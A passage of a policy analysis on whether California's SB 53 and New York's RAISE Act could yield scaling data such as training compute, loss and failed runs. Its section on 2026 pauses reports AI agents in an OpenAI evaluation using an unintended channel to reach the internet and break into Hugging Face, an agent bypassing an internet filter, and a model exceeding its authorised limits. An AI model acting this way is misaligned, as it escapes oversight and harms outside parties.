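Academic researchers, mostly at Stanford University, have produced a broader and more independent measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering a specific disclosure and worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers wrote reports for the other six. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, Google received no point on the indicator covering which of its products had supplied the most user data for training.

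Several indicators cover data that a scaling researcher needs, namely the size of the training data, the compute used in the final training run, the compute used including research and development, and the division of compute between stages of training. The total that includes research and development would count failed attempts, and the division between stages would separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. A company that earned all of these points would be close to publishing usable scaling data, although the index has no indicator for a series of losses.

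Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model that the researchers examined for each company:

| Company | Model | Downloadable weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
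| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

The total score is only a rough guide to scaling disclosure. Naming a web crawler earns as many points as disclosing training compute, so a company could raise its score considerably without disclosing any figures about its runs. The highest-scoring companies also tend to be the least relevant to the dispute. The larger of IBM's Granite 3.3 models has 8 billion parameters. To reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, IBM would have had to train it on about 2,100 trillion tokens, more than 120 times as many as in the best run of that size.

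Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which rounds the new average down to 40, lists data sources and compute among the low-scoring areas. The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Those four averaged about 22 and the other nine averaged 49, so the new companies account for roughly half of the fall.

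Some of the decline was real, though. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that British lawmakers criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 report late.

The index can't show whether SB 53 has changed anything, because its latest edition appeared in December 2025 and the law took effect the following month. The next edition will be the first to cover models released under the law. Even then, scores might rise because of the EU's rules or fall because the indicators are stricter.

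For now, the best evidence on SB 53's effect comes from comparing one developer's reports from before and after it took effect. In November 2025, after the governor had signed SB 53 but before it took effect, Google wrote in its card for Gemini 3 Pro that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. Google may have been preparing for the law, or it may have been responding to the complaints about Gemini 2.5. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February 2026 with the law in force, referred readers to the November card for the model's architecture, training data and hardware. Anthropic's habit of reusing its introduction also suggests that the law has not changed what developers disclose about training. There is no visible change in training figures, as one would expect, since the law doesn't require them. SB 53 may have had more effect on punctuality, because a company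 now has to publish its report when it deploys a new frontier model.

### Models whose weights are public

A developer that publicly releases a model's weights also discloses the number of parameters, because users can count them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* has the figure in its name. An outsider can use that number alone to put a practical limit on training compute. A model with 31 billion parameters would need about 540 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, 33 times as many as the best run of that size, so Gemma 4 is almost certainly below the threshold. Google doesn't disclose parameter counts for its Gemini models, the models the laws were written for.

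Public weights also let outsiders measure loss without relying on the developer's figure. They can run several models on the same new text, add up each model's loss, and divide by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which removes most of the effect of different tokenising methods. The comparison works best when the developer releases the base model from before reinforcement learning, since later training changes the probabilities the model assigns to ordinary text.

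The number of training tokens can't be counted from a model's weights, but some developers publish it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token. Using the 37 billion figure, C = 6ND gives training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Although neither state required it to report run outcomes, DeepSeek also said that the run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

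Meta disclosed more in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It reported that its largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Readers can check the compute figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. Meta also counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. It used smaller models to forecast the large model's result on a reasoning benchmark, and reported that the forecast was only slightly too low. The report gives this level of detail for a single training run.

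A year later Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. The weights were still available to download, so the change had nothing to do with keeping the model secret. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models' weights but scored lower on the index than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

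Smaller and publicly funded projects do better. Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five summaries of training data, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss model from a public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. With all three, other researchers could in principle repeat the training run and see whether they reached the same loss, which is a far stronger check than any transparency report allows.

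These models do not settle the dispute on their own, because the largest run with a full public account is well short of the disputed range. Llama 3's biggest model used 38% of the 10^26 threshold, while sceptics and believers disagree about runs at least ten times larger than that threshold. Mozilla estimates that open models reach the abilities of closed ones after about four and a half months, and it cites a similar figure from Epoch AI. But a developer can catch up in ability without matching the compute, for instance by distilling a larger model.

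## What the states receive in confidence, and what happens to unreleased models

The companies that carry out the largest training runs keep their models' weights and training figures private. They must send California some documents that the public can't read, and from January they must send similar ones to New York. An official could therefore know about a model that outside researchers have never heard of. But these filings concern catastrophic risk or corporate details, and neither law requires them to include a model's compute, its loss, or how a training run ended.

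### What the agencies receive

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, and the final RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, provide for four kinds of filing:

| Filing | Who files it | Who receives it | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Both states | Every three months by default | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
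| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Both states | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Whistleblower report | Employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules | California | When an employee has a concern | The employee's concern |
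| Registration statement | Large frontier developers | New York | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Identity, addresses, owners and contacts |

The internal-use summary is the filing most likely to mention a model before its release, but neither statute lists what it must contain. A developer could write that its engineers use an unreleased model to write code, that tests found no sign of sabotage, and that staff monitor what the model does. That description could apply equally to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and one trained with 10^27. The redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes, so they don't require a developer to tell the agency when it leaves a chart out of a summary. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to published documents, so it should cover the summaries.

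California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, takes summaries and incident reports through one confidential portal. Its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to the portal, repeats the duty to file summaries but doesn't specify their contents. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, whereas in New York the state's agency has to agree. National Law Review reports that guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

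Incident reports will reach New York sooner than California. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that give it reason to believe so, according to Infobae, which cites the official page of DIGIT, the office within the department that runs the RAISE Act. A report written in three days will probably contain little about causes. Both states allow developers to amend a report later but don't require it, so if an investigation traced the incident to a change in training, the agency might never find out.

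Whistleblowers could reveal more, because an employee may know what loss a run reached or why managers cancelled it. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, although anyone, including an employee, may report a suspected safety incident to DIGIT. Neither whistleblowing nor incident reporting suits a complaint about poor training results, because an employee who reported only that a run of 10^27 operations had disappointing results would not be describing a catastrophic risk or an obvious breach of either law.

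New York's registration statement has the least to do with training. The section reproduced by Public.Law requires a company to give its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The RAISE Act's secrecy clause doesn't mention these statements, so the public might be able to get them through an ordinary records request. Unless New York uses its power to ask for more, they would be useful for studying who owns AI companies, but not for studying scaling.

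DIGIT is still hiring. On 21 September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) identifies the hire as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. It adds that department staff with experience in AI, cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would follow.

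A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and, according to The Paypers, help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 New York scientists will contribute to its work. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act won't change this for unreleased models. DIGIT may learn of such a model from an internal-use summary, but the law doesn't give the centre a right to test it.

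### Who can read the filings

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and California also exempts whistleblower reports. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use summaries filed under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The exemption probably still applies despite the mismatch, because section 1422 requires DIGIT to create a way to submit the summaries "confidentially" and to limit who sees them. A company could also claim protection for trade secrets under the general records law.

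New York can share its internal-use summaries more widely within government than California can. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor will receive the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets redacted, though the statute permits this without requiring it.

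*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would inform officials in other states but not researchers. If a developer voluntarily included its training compute in a summary to DIGIT, the figure could reach the attorney general and regulators in several other states, but New York's records law would still exempt the copies from disclosure.

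The public will get a yearly report on safety incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Cal OES must produce it from 1 January 2027 and send it to the Legislature and the governor. California's Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblower complaints. DIGIT's annual reports begin a year later, on 1 January 2028.

So few companies train frontier models that the agencies may have to leave out many details to keep the reports anonymous. If a report described a coding model that hid its actions from its developer in July, readers could probably guess the company from news coverage. A safer version would count one incident of deception. Neither version would help a scaling researcher much, since a rise from two incidents to five could come from larger models, wider use or more careful monitoring.

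New York's report has a broader scope, because DIGIT must include any information it "deems relevant to frontier model safety", along with recommended changes to the law. DIGIT could, for example, report that large developers were using six unreleased models internally, without naming the companies. Outsiders would then have a rough idea of how many finished models they can't see. DIGIT cannot include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, so it would probably leave out any individual model's compute or loss.

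### Why a failed run can leave no record

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access primarily for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A developer that lets twelve banks use a new model to look for flaws in their own software must therefore publish a report, but one that only lets an outside laboratory test the model for dangerous abilities doesn't have to. A preview for customers who also send back comments could count as either deployment or evaluation, depending on its primary purpose.

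A disappointing run isn't a critical safety incident either. The definition, which is the same in both states, covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
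4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^27 operations and predicts a loss of 1.859. Halfway through, the run diverges, meaning the loss climbs sharply and doesn't recover. The developer spends two weeks trying to fix the problem and then cancels the run. It may have lost hundreds of millions of dollars and learned something important about the limits of its method, but it has nothing to report to either state, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

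The filings that a run produces depend on what the developer does with the model afterwards:

| What happens | Transparency report | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run diverges and the developer cancels it | No | No | No |
| The finished model disappoints and nobody uses it | No | No | No |
| The developer uses the model only internally | No | Only if an event meets the definition | Yes, if the developer assesses the catastrophic risk of that use |
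| The developer decides the model is too dangerous to release | No | Only if an event meets the definition | Possibly, if staff use it |
| The developer gives selected customers access | Yes | Only if an event meets the definition | Possibly, if staff also use it |

The laws give the public no notice of a cancelled run, which leaves the selection bias in published results untouched.

### The pauses and shelved models of 2026

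The public learned of several interrupted runs and withheld models in 2026, but not through documents that SB 53 required. The RAISE Act's duties had not yet begun.

| Case | How the public learned | Public document required | What California might have received | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, August | Company announcement | None for the pause | An internal-use summary; an incident report on the attack that led to the pause, if it qualified | Safety |
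| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Company report | None for the pause | The same kinds of filing | Safety |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Newspaper report | None without deployment | An internal-use summary, if staff used the model | Safety |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Press report | None without deployment | An internal-use summary, if staff used the model | Unclear |

The August pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves). Narayan reports that OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills in July with some safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were instances of an unreleased internal research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

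Whether OpenAI had to report this to California is debatable. The attack doesn't appear to have caused death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so only the clause on deception might apply. The agents got round OpenAI's controls by using a communication channel that nobody had thought to block, which isn't necessarily deception. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because this evaluation tested hacking, not deception. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the event qualified, OpenAI had to report it to California by 4 August. Under New York's rule, the deadline would have been 23 July.

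On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. SB 53 didn't require either disclosure. But if the new safety rules materially changed OpenAI's framework under the law, the company had to publish the change within 30 days, along with a justification that might have mentioned the pause. Because the pause affected reinforcement learning, mentioning it would not have shown the returns to larger pretraining runs.

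In the September case, OpenAI stopped a training run partway through. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in the run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. An Associated Press report instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

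OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear how much training stopped. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, ordinary pretraining could have continued, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. If it applies only to inference, pretraining stopped too. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the stopped run's compute or loss, or say whether it restarted the run.

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra through the press. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments if it had released the model, but withholding it removed that duty.

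None of these safety decisions is evidence of falling returns. A model that exceeds its authority may do so partly because it is more capable than its predecessors. The run OpenAI stopped could have been either ahead of its forecast or behind it. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have come from a new pretraining run, since its name suggests an update to GPT-6 Astra.

A company could also claim that it withheld a disappointing model for safety reasons, because that sounds better to investors than admitting the model was no better than the last one. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and a false claim that a model was too dangerous to release would probably breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban would not obviously apply if the company instead blamed a change in commercial plans.

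Google's decision to shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro, which United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), may be more relevant to the scaling dispute, because the model's performance could have been the reason. The actual reason is unclear. If the model missed its predicted loss despite a larger pretraining run, that would be good evidence for sceptics of scaling. If Google simply decided to move on to Gemini 4, which it announced on 30 September, the decision might reflect unusually fast progress. If the model was too expensive to run, the decision would be weak evidence for either. A transparency report would not have settled why Google shelved the model, but Google would at least have had to summarise its risk assessments in it.

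### When developers use unreleased models themselves

The confidential filings may capture the unreleased models that matter most. Narayan notes that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A company has good reason to use its best model for its own research, even if it considers the model too risky or too expensive to sell. Under both laws, a large developer's framework must cover "extensive" internal use, and the state receives a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use.

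A developer's quarterly summaries could give officials some information about how training runs turn out. Suppose a developer reports in its summary for the first quarter of 2027 that its engineers have begun to use an unreleased model. In the second quarter it reports that most of its researchers now rely on the model, and in the third it doesn't mention the model. An official would know that the developer had finished a model, found it useful and then stopped discussing it. Researchers currently have to wait for a leak or a company announcement to learn even this much.

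The official still wouldn't know why the model had disappeared from the summaries. The developer might have replaced it with a better one, found it unsafe, or changed how it wrote its assessments. A summary also doesn't have to include the model's compute, its loss, the company's forecast, or other attempts to train it. A developer could leave out sensitive indicators of faster research, as Anthropic did in its public risk report.

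Some internal models may not appear in the filings. Neither law defines extensive use, and it isn't clear whether running a model only in tests, as OpenAI was doing in July, counts as internal use. New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, DIGIT might not be entitled to a summary, but the law could apply if an engineer in the company's Manhattan office also used it.

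The summaries would also favour successful runs. Suppose a company trains three models with 10^27 operations each. It sells the first and uses the second only internally because it is unusually good at hacking. It abandons the third when its loss stops improving at 1.88. The public receives a transparency report on the first model, and the two states may receive a summary that mentions the second. Neither document mentions the third, although it is the only one that supports a sceptic's case.

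## Whether the states could require scaling figures

New York could probably make developers report their training compute without passing another law. DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, can make rules and decides what goes into the registration statement. California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53, so the Legislature would have to act. Loss and failed runs would be harder to require even in New York, because they are less directly related to safety.

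### New York's two routes

The first route is section 1429 of the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate. It authorises DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the law, and the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. Any such requirement must fit the law's underlying purpose. The section's examples, which are not exhaustive, include follow-up information about safety incidents and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

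The word "consider" probably lets DIGIT impose new requirements as well as study them. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the section as a power to issue regulations that could include additional reporting. A developer could argue that DIGIT may only study new requirements, but that reading is weak because an agency doesn't need permission to think about a rule, and another section already tells DIGIT to recommend changes to the law in its annual report.

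The requirement to serve safety is a more serious limit. All the examples in section 1429 concern incidents or safety plans, and courts often interpret a general power in light of the examples beside it. DIGIT would therefore need to connect each new field with catastrophic risk, and some connections are much stronger than others:

| Possible field | Best connection with safety | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|
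| Total training compute | The law already uses compute to decide which models need oversight | Good |
| Compute used in reinforcement learning | It can add dangerous abilities without a larger pretraining run | Good |
| Loss | An unexpected fall may precede a jump in capability | Arguable |
| Models finished but never released | Someone could steal the weights, or staff could use them unsafely | Arguable |
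| Runs that diverged or stalled | Little, since the run produced no dangerous model | Poor |

New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made choices that belonged to the legislature. The court reached this conclusion partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. A developer challenging a compute rule would point to the annual compute-cost filing that legislators removed from the RAISE bill in 2025. DIGIT could answer that the legislature later gave it an express power over reporting, which the health agency had lacked.

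The second route is the registration statement. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Because the section then lists corporate details such as owners and addresses, a court might decide that DIGIT can ask only for more information of that kind, but the wording is broad enough that DIGIT could plausibly add a field for compute.

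A compute field in the statement developers file with DIGIT would work differently than one in a transparency report. Developers must renew the statement whenever the reported information changes materially. If DIGIT asked for the compute used in a developer's largest training run, a later run four times larger would probably require a new filing, even if the developer never released the model. DIGIT could also fine the developer $1,000 for each day it failed to correct a false figure. Unlike the law's general ban on false statements, this fine would apply whether or not the figure had misled anyone about catastrophic risk.

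DIGIT would still have to decide whether to publish the figure. The law requires it to publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, but not the statements themselves. A rule under section 1429 could require large developers to publish the figure directly, and those that failed to comply could face the law's ordinary penalties. DIGIT could recover the cost of the scheme, because large developers each pay a share of the office's operating expenses.

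DIGIT's published guidance has so far dealt with narrower matters. National Law Review's compliance guide, written after 17 November 2026, describes instructions for registration and quarterly summaries but doesn't mention a proposed rule on compute or loss. Spangler reported in September that Governor Hochul had raised the possibility of a further requirement of a different kind, an AI "kill switch". Ordinary rules in New York need a public comment period of at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in December 2026 couldn't normally take effect with the law on 1 January.

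### Why California would need an amendment

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules, and the office must revoke the designation if it no longer is. The office can't use this power to require developers to include compute figures in their transparency reports.

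The office could also add a field for training compute to the form for internal-use summaries, but SB 53 would not require developers to fill it in. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, so legislators would have to create any reporting requirement.

Supporters of such an amendment could cite one of the Legislature's findings, which refers to a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert the public to serious risks. A finding explains why legislators passed a law and can guide its interpretation, but it doesn't give an agency a power that the rest of the law doesn't grant.

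California's Attorney General might obtain figures in a lawsuit. If a company claimed that its model had used only 9 × 10^25 operations and therefore needed no transparency report, the state could demand the records behind that number. The state would learn about only one company's model, perhaps years after training, and a court could keep the records secret. Californians would learn more from a New York publication rule, since the largest developers do business in both states and anyone could read a figure published in New York.

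### What other American measures have asked for

The federal government has already tried to collect information about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require companies developing models above that threshold to report their current and planned training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence.

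In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to begin one within six months. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The proposal didn't include a standard field for total compute or loss, but officials could have asked about a run's size and progress.

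The timing of these notices would have helped anyone studying failed runs. Suppose a company reported in March that it planned to start a large run in June, but its October notice didn't mention one. Officials could have asked whether the company had postponed the run, finished it or given up. The public would have learned little directly, since the department intended to keep the answers confidential. Neither state law requires a similar notice when a run begins.

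President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal. The episode shows a government can define a duty around planned runs, but the federal duty rested on national defence powers that New York and California don't have. The duty also ended before there were several years of reports from which to judge whether companies' answers were comparable.

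California requires developers to disclose one number used directly in the scaling formula. AB 2013, a separate law on training data in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their datasets, including the number of data points. Developers may give general ranges. The law also doesn't define a data point, so one company could count tokens while another counts web pages, each of which might contain a thousand tokens or more.

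Even a range in tokens could be too wide to use, like the European template's top band of more than 10 trillion. Dataset size also differs from the amount of training, because a developer can use the same text more than once. A company with 5 trillion tokens of text could train on it three times, for a total of 15 trillion.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the New York and California laws but also requires independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits due from 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it had to do. If a company's framework promised new tests after every fourfold increase in compute, an auditor would need the compute figures to check that it had run them. The auditor could approve the company's compliance without looking at compute if the framework had no such rule.

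An auditor could therefore make a scaling figure more reliable, but only if another rule or promise had already made the figure relevant. A New York compute field might also be cheaper to verify if outside auditors were already examining developers' records for Illinois.

### The safety case for compute and loss

The simplest argument for a compute field is that compute determines which models the laws cover. DIGIT can't easily enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations if developers disclose none of their totals. But DIGIT's reporting rules apply to frontier developers, so a company that claims never to have crossed the threshold would also claim that it didn't have to report. The field would be more useful for a covered company that has released several models, since DIGIT could ask for each model's total and check which models needed a transparency report.

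Compute figures could also help officials understand a sudden gain in a dangerous ability. Suppose a new model is far better at hacking than its predecessor. If the developer used four times as much pretraining compute, other companies planning runs of that size might soon reach the same level. If the improvement came from a small amount of extra reinforcement learning, many more companies might be able to copy it, and officials would have less time to prepare.

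The case for requiring loss figures is weaker because they don't identify any particular danger. A model might become slightly better at predicting ordinary text without getting better at designing weapons. New York could still cite OpenAI, whose figures Pachocki released in November to support common limits on AI development. If a leading developer thinks loss could help set those limits, DIGIT could reasonably find that reporting it would serve safety. DIGIT would then have to choose a common test text and keep it out of training data, which would take much more work than adding a line to a form.

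Developers would object that these numbers are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets a government had promised to protect can amount to taking a company's property, but that a company has a weaker claim if it submits data knowing the agency may disclose them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

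A rounded compute total reveals much less than a list of ingredients. It doesn't disclose the training data, model design or reinforcement learning method. Meta published a far more precise figure for Llama 3. DIGIT would still need to write protections into its rule, because the RAISE Act's redaction provision applies to documents published under the transparency section and might not cover a requirement created under section 1429. But if the rule let companies redact the figure whenever they called it secret, it might produce very little data.

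xAI has already brought a similar challenge against AB 2013. In a lawsuit filed on 29 December 2025, it claimed that California's training-data law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't identified particular trade secrets that it would have to reveal. This was a preliminary ruling, so it doesn't establish that AB 2013 is constitutional. It does suggest that a developer would need to explain how a rounded number would expose something specific and valuable.

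The claim about compelled speech depends partly on what a state asks for. Courts generally give governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a commercial product than to require opinions. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court ruled for the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that required reports on how it handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report training compute is easier to defend because compute is a count of operations. Requiring developers to explain why a run "failed" would be more vulnerable to challenge, since they might have to characterise their own work. DIGIT could reduce the problem by asking only for a date, an amount of compute and a last measured loss.

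Developers could also object that the figures would help competitors. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is more sensitive than total compute. A rival that learned in early 2025 that OpenAI had moved much of its compute into reinforcement learning might have changed its own plans. DIGIT could address this by delaying publication for a year. Officials would still have the current figures, and researchers could use the older ones to test scaling laws, but investors deciding whether to fund the next run would have to wait.

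Another objection is that the legislatures wanted to prevent catastrophes, so companies shouldn't have to report data just to help economists or settle arguments about AI progress. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, partly answers this. It describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence that can inform future policy, with government bodies able to verify what companies claim. Evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities might arrive fits that description.

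DIGIT would find it harder to justify asking for evidence about whether a bigger training run is a good investment. Officials might need to know that a model used roughly four times as much compute as the last one, but they would have more trouble explaining why they needed the model's loss to three decimal places. Researchers would probably get only the scaling figures that officials could also use, at the precision officials needed.

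### Federal preemption

Congress hasn't passed a law overriding state rules of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts to override them over the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, so a state considering a new rule could lose funding even if the rule survived in court.

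On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A New York compute field would at least be hard to challenge as conflicting with federal compute reporting, because the federal government abandoned its own. The courts haven't settled the broader argument. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled.

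Political pressure can stop a state law without a ruling. Utah's HB 286 would have required public safety plans from large developers training models above 10^26 operations. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

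The most relevant proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. To add a compute field, New York's DIGIT must show that the field serves safety and transparency, but the stronger its case, the more clearly the field would count as risk transparency and fall under the ban. If DIGIT called the field economic research instead, it might avoid the ban but lose its own authority to adopt the rule.

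The bill may change. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a proposal that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hasn't released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic control makes a federal minimum more likely than a complete ban on state rules, though Congress might pass neither.

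A federal minimum wouldn't automatically preserve a state's requirement to report compute. Someone would have to decide whether a reporting duty makes New York's law "more protective" when it doesn't require any additional safeguard. On the panel Keith reports, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that companies need one consistent national approach. His concern has some merit here, because if five states counted compute in five different ways, companies would be burdened and researchers couldn't compare the figures. A single federal requirement to report compute could satisfy both Schruers and Alan Butler of EPIC, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

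### A compute figure to the nearest factor of two

DIGIT could require developers to publish total training compute to the nearest factor of two, with reinforcement learning stated separately. This modest field would be the easiest to defend. The permitted answers would be 1, 2, 4 or 8 × 10^26 operations and so on, with smaller steps available for reinforcement learning. A published figure of 8 × 10^26 would mean that the true total was between about 5.7 and 11.3 × 10^26.

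This rounding is coarse enough that many disagreements about counting would not change the reported figure. All possible totals for the invented project discussed earlier, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, round to 1 × 10^26. A developer whose total is near the boundary between two answers could still move up or down a step by changing its counting method, so DIGIT would need to publish a counting rule.

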